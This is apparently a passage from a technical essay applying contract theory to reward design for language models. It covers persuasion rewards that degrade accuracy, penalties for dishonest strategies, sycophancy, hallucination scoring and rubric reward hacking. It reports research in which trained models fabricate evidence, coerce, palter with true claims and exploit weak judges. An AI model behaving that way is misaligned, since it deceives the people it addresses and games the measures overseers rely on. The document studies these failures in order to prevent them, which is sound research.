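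A language model's answers shift more gradually because the KL penalty discourages large changes, but there is a similar point of balance. Suppose false replies score Δ points higher than true ones for persuasion, and the principal adds a bonus of w points for a true reply. The ideal optimized policy multiplies the odds of a false reply by exp((Δ − w)/β), so a bonus smaller than Δ reduces the loss of accuracy but doesn't prevent it. With Δ = 1, β = 0.5 and 20% false replies at the start, the share of false replies rises to 65% without a bonus and 40% with a bonus of 0.5. A bonus of 1 keeps it at 20%, and a bonus of 1.5 lowers it to 8%.

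Measures of accuracy are usually noisy, and an agent that dislikes risk must be paid to bear the noise. Write s1 for r·σ1² and s2 for r·σ2², the agent's dislike of risk times the noise in each measure. With the cost function of the example, the best rewards in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model are

α1 = (B1(1 + s2) − γ·s2·B2) / D

α2 = (B2(1 + s1) − γ·s1·B1) / D

where D = (1 + s1)(1 + s2) − γ²·s1·s2. The table sets B1, B2 and s1 to 1 and γ to 0.5.

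| Noise in the accuracy measure, s2 | Best persuasion reward | Best accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| infinite | 0.29 | 0 |

Both rewards fall as the accuracy measure gets noisier. The principal pays less for accuracy because a noisier measure exposes the agent to more risk. It must then pay less for persuasion too, or the agent would shift effort from accuracy to persuasion. The last row shows the earlier case, in which the principal could not measure accuracy at all.

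A model in training is not risk-averse, so it needs no compensation for being scored by an unreliable fact-checker. The checker's random errors slow learning but tend to average out over thousands of scored replies. Errors that consistently favour one kind of false claim do not average out. Holmstrom's informativeness principle holds that any signal informative about an agent's action is valuable for setting incentives. This suggests that even a poor accuracy score is worth using, though the argument is weaker for a model that can learn which false claims the checker misses, because the score then becomes less informative as training goes on.

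### Penalizing dishonest persuasion

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies on their simulated prosecutors. The first two left the reward unchanged. One was a prompt that defined all 42 persuasion strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. The other added demonstrations free of misaligned strategies. To produce these, the researchers had either the untrained prosecutor or a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, argue 200 of the training cases. They kept 614 trials from each model in which an automated judge found no misaligned strategy, and trained the prosecutor to imitate them.

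Before any training on persuasion, these measures reduced the number of misaligned strategies per trial by the following amounts.

| Remedy | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Guidance and the model's own clean trials | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean trials | 45.1% | 16.4% |

The researchers then trained all these models for 100 steps with belief shift as the reward, and the models quickly returned to misaligned strategies. Models that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer of these strategies than models without demonstrations at the same step. The covariance condition would predict the return to misaligned strategies. Demonstrations make dishonest replies rarer at the start, but training makes them more common again as long as the reward favours those that remain.

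For the next remedy, the automated judge checked each trial for the 11 misaligned strategies, and the researchers subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each one it found. A prosecutor facing the stubborn juror could gain at most 0.9 in belief, so the penalty for three misaligned strategies cancelled the largest possible gain. The table shows the results after 200 steps of training with the guidance prompt.

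| Starting point | Model | Fall in misaligned strategies | Rise in belief shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 4 billion | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| No demonstrations | 8 billion | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 4 billion | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations | 8 billion | 60.5% | 48.5% |

As in the theory, adding the second reward limited the gain in persuasion. The belief shift still rose, but by less than the 76% in the smaller model and 132% in the larger one that came from training on persuasion alone with the basic prompt. Demonstrations from the stronger model reduced this loss, probably because they gave the prosecutor honest arguments that worked, and training can only amplify arguments a model already produces. Prosecutors that had imitated the models' own clean trials had about the same results as those without demonstrations.

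The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, which includes fabrication. This may be partly because coercion is largely a matter of phrasing. A prosecutor can stop announcing that guilt is now 90% likely without losing any evidence, but if it drops an invented confession, it may lose the strongest item in its case. The penalty's design may also have contributed, because the judge recorded only whether each strategy appeared in a trial. A prosecutor that had already invented one document therefore received no extra penalty for inventing five more.

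The last remedy taught the models to recognize fabrications. Wei and colleagues assembled true and false statements about the cases and trained the prosecutor to tell them apart while also training it to persuade. The models' own inventions averaged about 10 words and the real evidence about 33, so the prosecutor could have sorted them by length. The researchers therefore added false items made by changing one detail of real evidence, and true items made by rewording it. The models became very good at detection but hardly changed their behaviour. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without much improving detection, so prosecutors evidently fabricated mainly because fabrication was rewarded.

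A weakness of these results is that the same Qwen model played the juror, decided the penalties and counted the misaligned strategies in the final evaluation. A prosecutor that learned to hide its fabrications from this judge would have appeared to stop fabricating. However, the human check described earlier included penalized models, and people agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts on the six most common strategies. The relative performance of the remedies was also much the same when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, played the juror. These checks make it unlikely that the whole improvement was illusory, but an independent judge would have provided better evidence of its size.

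### An instruction to be truthful

Experiments with human participants suggest that how much persuasiveness a model loses by being accurate depends on what it is arguing for. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In one study, 814 people talked to GPT-4o, which was allowed to lie. In the next, 818 people talked to the same model, which was instructed to persuade them using only accurate and truthful arguments.

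| | Permission to lie | Instruction to be truthful |
|---|---|---|
| False claims when arguing for the theory | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| False claims when arguing against it | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Rise in belief after arguments for it | 11.9 points | 4.6 points |
| Fall in belief after arguments against it | 12.9 points | 11.0 points |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Being truthful made a model much less persuasive when it defended a conspiracy theory, but had little or no effect when it attacked one. This is expected if true evidence mostly counts against the theories, and automated fact-checking rated 91% of the participants' theories as false.

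Some of the fall in the third row occurred because the model did not promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations in which it should have. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations, in which the model often began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Where the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64% of its earlier effect, or roughly 7.6 points. By this arithmetic, a little over half of the reduction came from weaker arguments and the rest from conversations in which the model did not promote the theory.

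Costello and colleagues recruited the two groups separately, so the comparison is not randomized, although similar recruitment makes a large difference between the groups unlikely. More importantly, they changed only an instruction and did not reward the model for accuracy or train it to persuade. The British prosecutors also had an instruction to be honest, and Wei and colleagues found that even detailed guidance lost its effect once training rewarded belief change. An instruction may therefore be enough for a campaign that only prompts a model, but not for one that also optimizes it on voters' reactions.

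### Misleading with true claims

Even with the instruction, the chatbot increased belief in theories that were almost all false, though few of its claims were false. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. For example, a chatbot arguing that NASA staged the Moon landings could truthfully say that the flag moves in the film and that NASA probably recorded over its original tapes of the first moonwalk. It would mislead by leaving out that an astronaut was handling the flag and that copies of the broadcast survive.

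The researchers also looked at the quarter of conversations with the highest average accuracy. When the model was allowed to lie, arguments for the theory raised belief by 11.5 points in these conversations, almost exactly the overall average. When it was told to be truthful, they raised belief by 5.1 points. The model therefore did not need many falsehoods to persuade people of something false.

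A score that checks each claim separately misses this, because a fact the model left out is not among the claims. Adding such a score to a persuasion reward penalizes lying but not paltering, so training could move a model from one to the other. In the theory's terms, the principal has not measured whether the claims together create a true impression.

Scoring omissions is a partial solution. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes rewarding an answer both for the truth of its claims and for its recall, the share of relevant true facts it includes. The chatbot's argument about the Moon landings would score well on truth but badly on recall. But no one has a complete list of relevant facts, so the method uses a checklist of what the model could state correctly before this training. A checklist also doesn't measure how prominently an answer mentions the awkward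 facts.

### The smallest penalty that stops sycophancy growing

Shapira and colleagues derive the exact penalty a principal needs to keep optimization from increasing sycophancy. They look for the policy that is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary optimization would produce, while being no more likely than the base policy to agree with a user's false belief.

The possible replies fall into two groups, those that agree with the false belief and those that correct it. The KL divergence between two policies then has two parts, one for how they divide probability between the groups and one for how they distribute it within each group. The requirement limits only the total probability of agreement. The closest policy that meets it therefore lowers that total to the limit and keeps the optimized policy's relative probabilities within each group.

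Subtracting a fixed penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply has exactly this effect. As before, let t = 1/β, and let m_agree and m_correct be the average of exp(t·reward) over the base policy's agreeing and correcting replies. The penalty multiplies m_agree by exp(−tλ). The share of agreeing replies stays at its base level when the two averages are equal, which gives

λ = (1/t) × log(m_agree / m_correct)

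If this value is negative, optimization already reduces agreement, and the penalty λ should be zero. If every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correction, λ is one point, which gives the same balance as between the false and true replies above.

The right penalty on agreeing replies usually depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward, measured here by t. Suppose all corrections score 1, while half of the agreeing replies score 0 and half score 2. The penalty that keeps the share of agreeing replies at the base policy's level is then 0.43 at t = 1 and 0.66 at t = 2. If that share is 20% and a developer keeps the 0.43 penalty at t = 2, it rises to 28%.

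The penalty is guaranteed only to prevent optimization from making sycophancy worse, so a model that agreed with 40% of false beliefs beforehand may still do so afterward. This guarantee is exact only for the ideal optimized policy. A separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It controls only the average, so agreement can still increase on some of those prompts if it decreases on others.

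To apply either version, a developer has to know which of a user's beliefs are false and detect when a reply agrees with them. Agreement is hard to detect when a reply neither endorses nor corrects a belief outright, and a model being optimized may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement score from the reward. That result supports the general approach but does not show that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of a model's other qualities than a cruder one would.

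### Training on the truth of each claim

Developers can also reward accuracy directly. Until recently this was too slow for long answers, because a checker has to extract every claim and search for evidence about it. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reduced the time for one answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one of the models from the British persuasion experiments, on a reward with up to three parts:

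F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the search results support. Here λ is only the weight on detail. The first part rewards accuracy, and the second rewards detail. The third is a kind of approval signal, because a language model compares the answer with one from the original model. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o judged the trained model's answer more helpful than the original's.

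| Reward | Supported share of claims | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and approval | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
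| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding only accuracy created the multitask problem in reverse, making answers more accurate but less useful. In an early run, when someone asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, then recited correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well made this worse, because general facts are an easy way to add true claims. Adding the approval signal largely solved the problem and lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points compared with the accuracy reward alone.

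When accuracy was included in the reward, a model of the same size made more supported claims and half as many unsupported ones, and its answers became slightly more popular. This is good evidence that the original model's training neglected accuracy. When a model starts well below what it can achieve, improving its accuracy need not greatly reduce approval, or the reverse. By contrast, the information prompt in the British experiments added many false claims along with the true ones, and nothing in that setting discouraged the false ones.

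The experiment does not show how much persuasion a campaign would lose by rewarding accuracy, because the model was answering requests for information, not arguing for a side. The accuracy figures also come from automated checks, and no people verified the answers. Chen and colleagues used different models for checking in training and in evaluation, which reduces the risk that the trained model had learned one checker's quirks, but both checkers followed the same procedure.

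### Guessing and saying "I don't know"

An accuracy score also needs a rule for questions the model doesn't answer. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it always guesses, it gets about 64 right and 36 wrong. If it admits ignorance, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Counting correct answers therefore rewards guessing. Scoring the percentage of attempted answers that are correct would instead give the model 100% for admitting ignorance and about 64% for guessing, but a model that answered one easy question correctly and declined the other 99 would also get 100%.

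*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that right-or-wrong scoring is one reason models keep inventing facts. If a correct answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this kind of scoring and gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The argument is mainly about tests, but a training reward with the same scoring gives guessing the same advantage.

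They propose a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold, c, that the instructions state openly. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c/(1 − c) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × c/(1 − c)

which is positive only if p is greater than c. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 for the middle case, but its formula gives 3.) In the example above, a penalty of 1 point leaves the guesser with 28 points and the honest model with 60.

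Such a rule can work only if a model can tell when it is likely to be wrong. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides some evidence that models can. GPT-4o declined to answer multiple-choice questions more often when its confidence was low, even when it was given no confidence threshold. Confidence predicted whether it declined about ten times as strongly as the other factors studied, such as question difficulty. *CalibraRL* (2026) uses a training objective that encourages correct answers and justified admissions of ignorance and discourages errors and needless refusals.

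A persuader that is unsure of a claim can leave it out, just as a model answering a question can say "I don't know." For example, a model acting as a prosecutor can avoid saying that a witness saw the theft if it is unsure whether the witness did. A penalty on false claims makes omission the better choice when the expected penalty exceeds what the claim would add to the juror's belief, so more persuasive claims need larger penalties.

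### When the accuracy score is itself a target

The main objection to rewarding accuracy is that an accuracy score is also a proxy, so a model can learn to raise it without becoming more accurate. Suppose a false claim gains g points for persuasion and a checker catches it with probability v. A penalty larger than g/v for each caught claim means that false claims lower the model's score on average. But if the checker always misses a certain kind of false claim, no penalty will discourage that kind, and training will favour it. Readers who catch most errors but miss the subtle ones create the same problem.

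Experiments with rubrics show how serious reward hacking can be. A rubric lists weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question, and a language model judges which ones an answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they had three models more advanced than the training judge check the criteria it had newly marked as met.

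With the weak judge, the share of these new credits that all three models rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Both judges mistakenly gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or offered a related idea in place of the right one. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge continued to improve.

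A better judge helps a lot, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a fault that it could not fix. They had the three advanced models compare medical answers from the original model and the version trained under the stronger judge. The three models rated the trained version better on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but rated the original better on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, the trained version gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

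The content of the rubrics is a likely explanation for the decline. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, made up 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent made up 8.6%. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the second. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. The British experiments showed the same pattern, except that voters rather than a rubric rewarded the additional claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not vary the weights, so they can't be sure that the imbalance caused the decline.

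The weak judge's errors support the objection to balanced measurement, because the model earned credit for qualities its answers lacked. The other fault, unbalanced rubrics, is not evidence against balanced measurement, because those rubrics hardly measured accuracy. The equal compensation principle suggests giving the truth of claims more weight, and Mahmoud and colleagues propose testing this by reweighting the criteria and adding penalties for specific faults.

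Other researchers are developing ways to detect or limit the gaming of rubrics. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases so that they can observe when a model begins to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list. It also tracks how far the training judge's scores exceed those of a stronger judge from another developer. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubric before training. If a rubric barely mentions accuracy, only this kind of repair can help, because randomly leaving out criteria cannot add a missing one.

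## Weakening the persuasion reward

A principal who cannot reliably score accuracy can still weaken the reward for persuasion. Economists call a deliberately weak reward a muted incentive. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend muted incentives when the neglected task is hard to measure and competes with the rewarded task for attention.

A developer can weaken a persuasion signal by raising the KL penalty, stopping training sooner, or choosing the best of 4 drafts instead of 12, which cuts the maximum KL distance from 1.6 to 0.6. The developer can also cap the reward, so that an extremely persuasive reply earns no more than a fairly persuasive one. Not optimizing on the signal at all is the closest match to paying a builder a fixed wage, except that the builder then follows the homeowner's wishes, while the model keeps whatever accuracy its base policy had.

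### Why a smaller reward may change nothing

Multiplying the reward by a small number is a simple way to try to weaken it, but in practice this may have no effect. In theory, the ideal optimized policy depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, the KL penalty coefficient, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty.

Best-of-N keeps the top-scoring draft, so multiplying every score by 0.1 doesn't change which draft it keeps. Many developers train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Wei and colleagues used for their prosecutors. GRPO samples a group of replies to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of each reply. Belief shifts of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 give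 advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and shifts a tenth as large give the same advantages.

Small differences can therefore have large effects. *ViRA* (2026) gives the example of a group of 12 replies in which 11 score the same and one scores slightly lower. The lower-scoring reply gets an advantage of −3.32, however small the gap. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two replies per group, the advantage depends only on which reply scored higher. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) describes a recommendation system in which one person's vote could count as much as the votes of 40, though it considers this a worst case.

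A developer can make the reward's scale matter again by not dividing by the standard deviation, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows for one kind of reward adjustment. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead is not enough, because a uniform cut in the reward still cancels out. Leaving the reward alone and raising the KL coefficient is simpler.

Even without normalization, a reward's size matters only relative to other terms in the training objective, such as a KL penalty. Some recent large-scale training uses no KL penalty, according to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Adam, a common algorithm for updating a model's parameters, largely adjusts for the overall scale of the objective. Shrinking the reward would therefore have little effect if a developer uses Adam without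 a KL penalty. To weaken the reward's influence, the developer would have to train for fewer steps or take smaller ones.

A reward can also be weighed against a second reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that when GRPO adds several rewards together before normalizing, changing their relative sizes can change which reply it favours. In the penalized prosecutor training, halving every part of the reward except the penalty would have had the same effect on the advantages as doubling the penalty, so weakening the persuasion reward there is equivalent to giving accuracy more weight.

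However, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) finds that the weight on one part of the reward matters only when the parts vary by similar amounts within a group of replies. For example, if the reward is an accuracy score plus 0.01 times a persuasion score, persuasion hardly counts when the replies differ in measured accuracy. But when they all get the same accuracy score, that score cancels out, and normalization restores the persuasion differences to full size. The small weight then gives no protection against errors that the accuracy checker misses.

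### When a strong reward is worth having

Whether to mute the reward at all depends on what the principal values. In the earlier example, an agent divides its effort between persuasion and accuracy, and γ measures how far work on one makes the other more burdensome. Suppose each unit of effort on persuasion is worth p to the principal and each unit on accuracy is worth a. One more unit of reward for persuasion raises persuasion effort by 1/(1 − γ²) and lowers accuracy effort by γ/(1 − γ²). The value to the principal changes by

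(p − γa) / (1 − γ²)

Raising the reward therefore helps only if p is greater than γa. The difference p − γa is also the numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward. The table uses γ = 0.5, p = 1 and an agent that cares somewhat about accuracy (m = 1).

| Reward for persuasion | Persuasion effort | Accuracy effort | Value if a = 1 | Value if a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
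| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The agent behaves the same way in the last two columns. A principal who values the two tasks equally should choose the strongest reward in the table, and one who values accuracy three times as much as persuasion should choose the weakest. These values leave out the agent's own cost of effort, which an employer would have to pay for. Including it would favour a more moderate reward even when p exceeds γa.

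The rule also assumes that accuracy can still fall. Once the agent has stopped working on accuracy, raising the persuasion reward makes it more persuasive without making it less accurate. This limit doesn't apply to a language model, because its replies can keep getting more false even after it stops working on accuracy.

The same criterion applies when KL distance is the shared resource and the correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy among the base policy's replies is −γ. If both are normally distributed, each unit of persuasiveness gained reduces accuracy by the same amount at every level of optimization pressure, so a principal should either optimize as hard as possible or not at all.

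In the British experiments, filtering Llama's drafts gained about 1.05 points of persuasion for each point of accuracy lost, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values a point of accuracy at less than that. Giving the newer GPT-4o the information prompt gained only about 0.2 points of persuasion for each point of accuracy lost, so it is worthwhile only for someone who values accuracy much less.

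A campaign that cares only about votes has a = 0 and will accept both trades. The argument for a fixed wage doesn't apply to it, because that argument holds only when the principal wants the unmeasured work done. A company whose help desk gives customers wrong answers should reject the second trade and perhaps the first. Muting therefore helps developers who want accuracy and can't measure it, but it doesn't protect voters from a campaign that chooses its own reward.

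### Is any amount of optimization safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if no change that raises it can lower the true reward. In one of their examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom is unhackable, since no set of rooms earns more proxy reward but less true reward than another. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more.

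That robot chooses among eight fixed plans, whereas a language model gives each reply a probability that can be adjusted gradually. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can mix its actions in every possible way, a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. A persuasion reward that could never reduce accuracy would therefore have to give every policy the same score, which would provide no training signal.

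This standard is strict because it counts a proxy as hackable if even one harmful change exists, whether or not training would find it. The researchers leave open whether a hackable proxy can be safe under limited optimization, which is the case that matters for muting.

### How quality changes with the dose

The best-known evidence is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized language models against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score, which they called the gold score. It rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL distance, the curves were close to

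best-of-N: gold score = d(A − Bd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(A − B·log d)

A and B are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so quality peaked at a larger KL distance. A larger language model started from a higher score but peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one.

These curves imply that a developer can optimize well past the best point before the model scores worse than it did at the start. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL distance. If the best N were 12, the developer would have to draw about 1,400 drafts to lose the whole gain. For reinforcement learning, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak.

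Gao and colleagues also compared different strengths of KL penalty. They found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and that the penalty acted much like stopping early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, raising the penalty and training for fewer steps both limit how far the model moves, but neither improves the gold score at a given distance.

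Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found similar patterns in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. Quality often declined before the model had finished its first pass through the training data. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

The scaling law of Aouad and colleagues also implies that training the reward model on ten times as many comparisons justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence from the base policy. The best penalty may also change during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty that weakened from one round to the next gave better results than a fixed one. Periodically replacing the base policy in the KL penalty with a more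 recent version of the model worked better still.

All these studies define quality as the approval of a stronger judge. A judge that favors confident answers may keep giving higher scores while accuracy falls, so a developer who stops optimizing when approval peaks may stop too late. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want.

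Studies that tracked correctness had mixed results. A smaller N would have avoided the loss of accuracy in Yu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and stopping early would have kept the full gain of the medical model that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with a weak judge. But neither experiment rewarded persuasion. In the experiments that did, the damage came early. Llama's accuracy fell with only 12 drafts, and the prosecutors' fabrications increased throughout their 100 training steps.

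Wei and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.01 in all their runs. At that value, the ideal formula multiplies the odds of one reply over another by e^10, or about 22,000, if it moves the juror's belief by 0.1 more. A penalty that weak can hardly have restrained the prosecutors, and the number of training steps was probably what limited them. Training the same prosecutor with several larger coefficients and counting fabrications each time would show how much accuracy a stronger penalty preserves for each point of persuasion lost.

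### Capping the reward

Capping the reward limits what any single reply can gain. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and B, the KL distance of the optimized policy is at most on the order of B/β. The formula for the optimized policy also implies that optimization can multiply the odds of a false reply by at most exp(B/β). If B/β is 0.5 and 20% of replies are initially false, that share cannot rise above about 29%, whatever the signal rewards.

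How much a cap helps depends on which false replies score well. The table shows the share of false replies in two of the earlier examples, with and without a cap. As before, t is 1/β, so a larger t means more pressure.

| Scores | t = 0 | t = 0.5 | t = 1 | t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false replies score 1, true ones 0 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 65% |
| The same, capped at 0.5 | 20% | 24% | 29% | 40% |
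| True replies score 1; 99% of false ones score 0 and 1% score 5 | 20% | 14% | 19% | 88% |
| The same, capped at 1 | 20% | 13% | 9% | 3% |

In the first two rows, false replies score higher on average than true ones, so any positive pressure makes them more common. The cap halves the gap in scores, which has the same effect as halving the pressure. This slows the loss of accuracy, but only t = 0 prevents it. Stopping early, raising the KL penalty and reducing N also slow the loss without preventing it.

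In the last two rows, the harm comes from a few sensational falsehoods. Weak pressure improves accuracy even without a cap, but the developer has to stop at the right moment. The cap removes the advantage of the sensational replies, so strong pressure keeps improving accuracy. In best-of-N with 512 drafts, the cap also reduces the false share from 64% to about 0.25%, if the developer breaks ties at random.

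The cap is hard to set. If it is too high, sensational replies still score highest, and if it is too low, many honest replies tie and the model learns nothing about which of them is better. A cap also interacts badly with GRPO's normalization. If 11 of 12 arguments reach the cap and an honest one falls just short, the honest one gets an advantage of −3.32.

Wang, Lin and colleagues found that bounding the reward reduced reward hacking in experiments where a reward model steered a language model as it generated text. They also cite Fu and colleagues, who recommend rewards that rise quickly at first and then level off. This research concerned general quality, so it supports bounding rewards to guard against extreme scores, but it provides little evidence on whether bounds help with false claims that are only slightly more persuasive than true ones.

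The persuasion experiments look more like the first two rows of the table, because neither showed an early improvement in accuracy. The evidence is thin, since the filter was tested at only one value of N with Llama, but it suggests that muting would have reduced the damage without removing it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* objects more generally that a policy kept close to its starting point is still optimizing the wrong reward.

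Muting the reward can even make a model less accurate. Wang, Lin and colleagues point out that a strong KL penalty preserves the base policy's faults as well as its strengths. In the earlier example of two replies, the common reply might repeat a popular misconception and the rare, higher-scoring one might correct it. Raising β from 0.25 to 1 would then cut the share of corrections from 86% to 23%.

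### Muting or measuring

Weakening the persuasion reward can at most return a model to its base policy, and the untrained prosecutors already fabricated evidence. Penalizing dishonest strategies reduced their use below that starting level, yet the prosecutors were still more persuasive than before training. An accuracy reward changes which replies score highest, while weakening the persuasion reward only reduces how much the scores matter. The best choice depends on what is wrong with the available accuracy score.

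A checker's random errors are a weak reason to prefer muting, because they tend to average out during training. Suppose a checker passes 70% of true replies and 30% of false ones. A bonus of w points for passing then favours true replies by 0.4w on average, so a bonus of 2.5 points cancels a one-point advantage for false ones. The errors are less likely to average out in best-of-N, which scores each draft only once.

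Systematic errors in the accuracy checker are a stronger reason to mute the persuasion reward. Suppose 20% of replies are false and score one point more than true ones, and the checker always catches one half of the false replies and never the other. A one-point penalty removes the advantage of those it catches. At t = 1, the false share rises to 32% with the checker, compared with 40% without it. At t = 2, it reaches 51% even with the checker, and nearly all of those false replies are the kind it misses. If the developer instead mutes the persuasion reward to t = 0.25, the false share is 24% without the checker and 22% with it. Muting is worth keeping even after a developer adds an accuracy score, because it limits the damage from errors that nobody has thought to measure.

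Combining the two approaches takes less checking than rewarding accuracy directly, which requires someone to check every reply used in training. A developer can train on persuasion alone, save the model at intervals, check a sample of replies from each version, and keep the last version whose accuracy is acceptable. This is early stopping based on accuracy instead of approval. The model is also optimized much less against the checker's judgments, because they are used only to choose among the saved versions.

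The samples must still be large. If about 20% of replies are false, checking 200 replies estimates that share to within about 5.5 percentage points. For a two-point drop in accuracy to be twice its standard error, the developer would need to check about 3,200 replies from each version. A developer who can check only a few hundred replies could miss a loss as large as the one the persuasion filter caused in Llama, and so has more reason to keep the reward weak.

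## Opponents, later outcomes and separate tasks as checks on accuracy

Developers who can check only a few hundred replies can still change who looks for errors, or when. They can reward a second model for exposing false claims, have users rate advice only after seeing how it turned out, or assign the checking to a model that isn't rewarded for persuading.

### Rewarding an opponent for exposing errors

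In a debate, two models argue for different answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Each debater is rewarded only for persuading the judge, like the prosecutors in the simulated trials, but the other debater can attack its false claims. In Baker's terms, the opponent can make the measure, here the judge's decision, respond positively to accuracy. Accuracy then helps a debater persuade, much as work on one task helps another when the two are complements.

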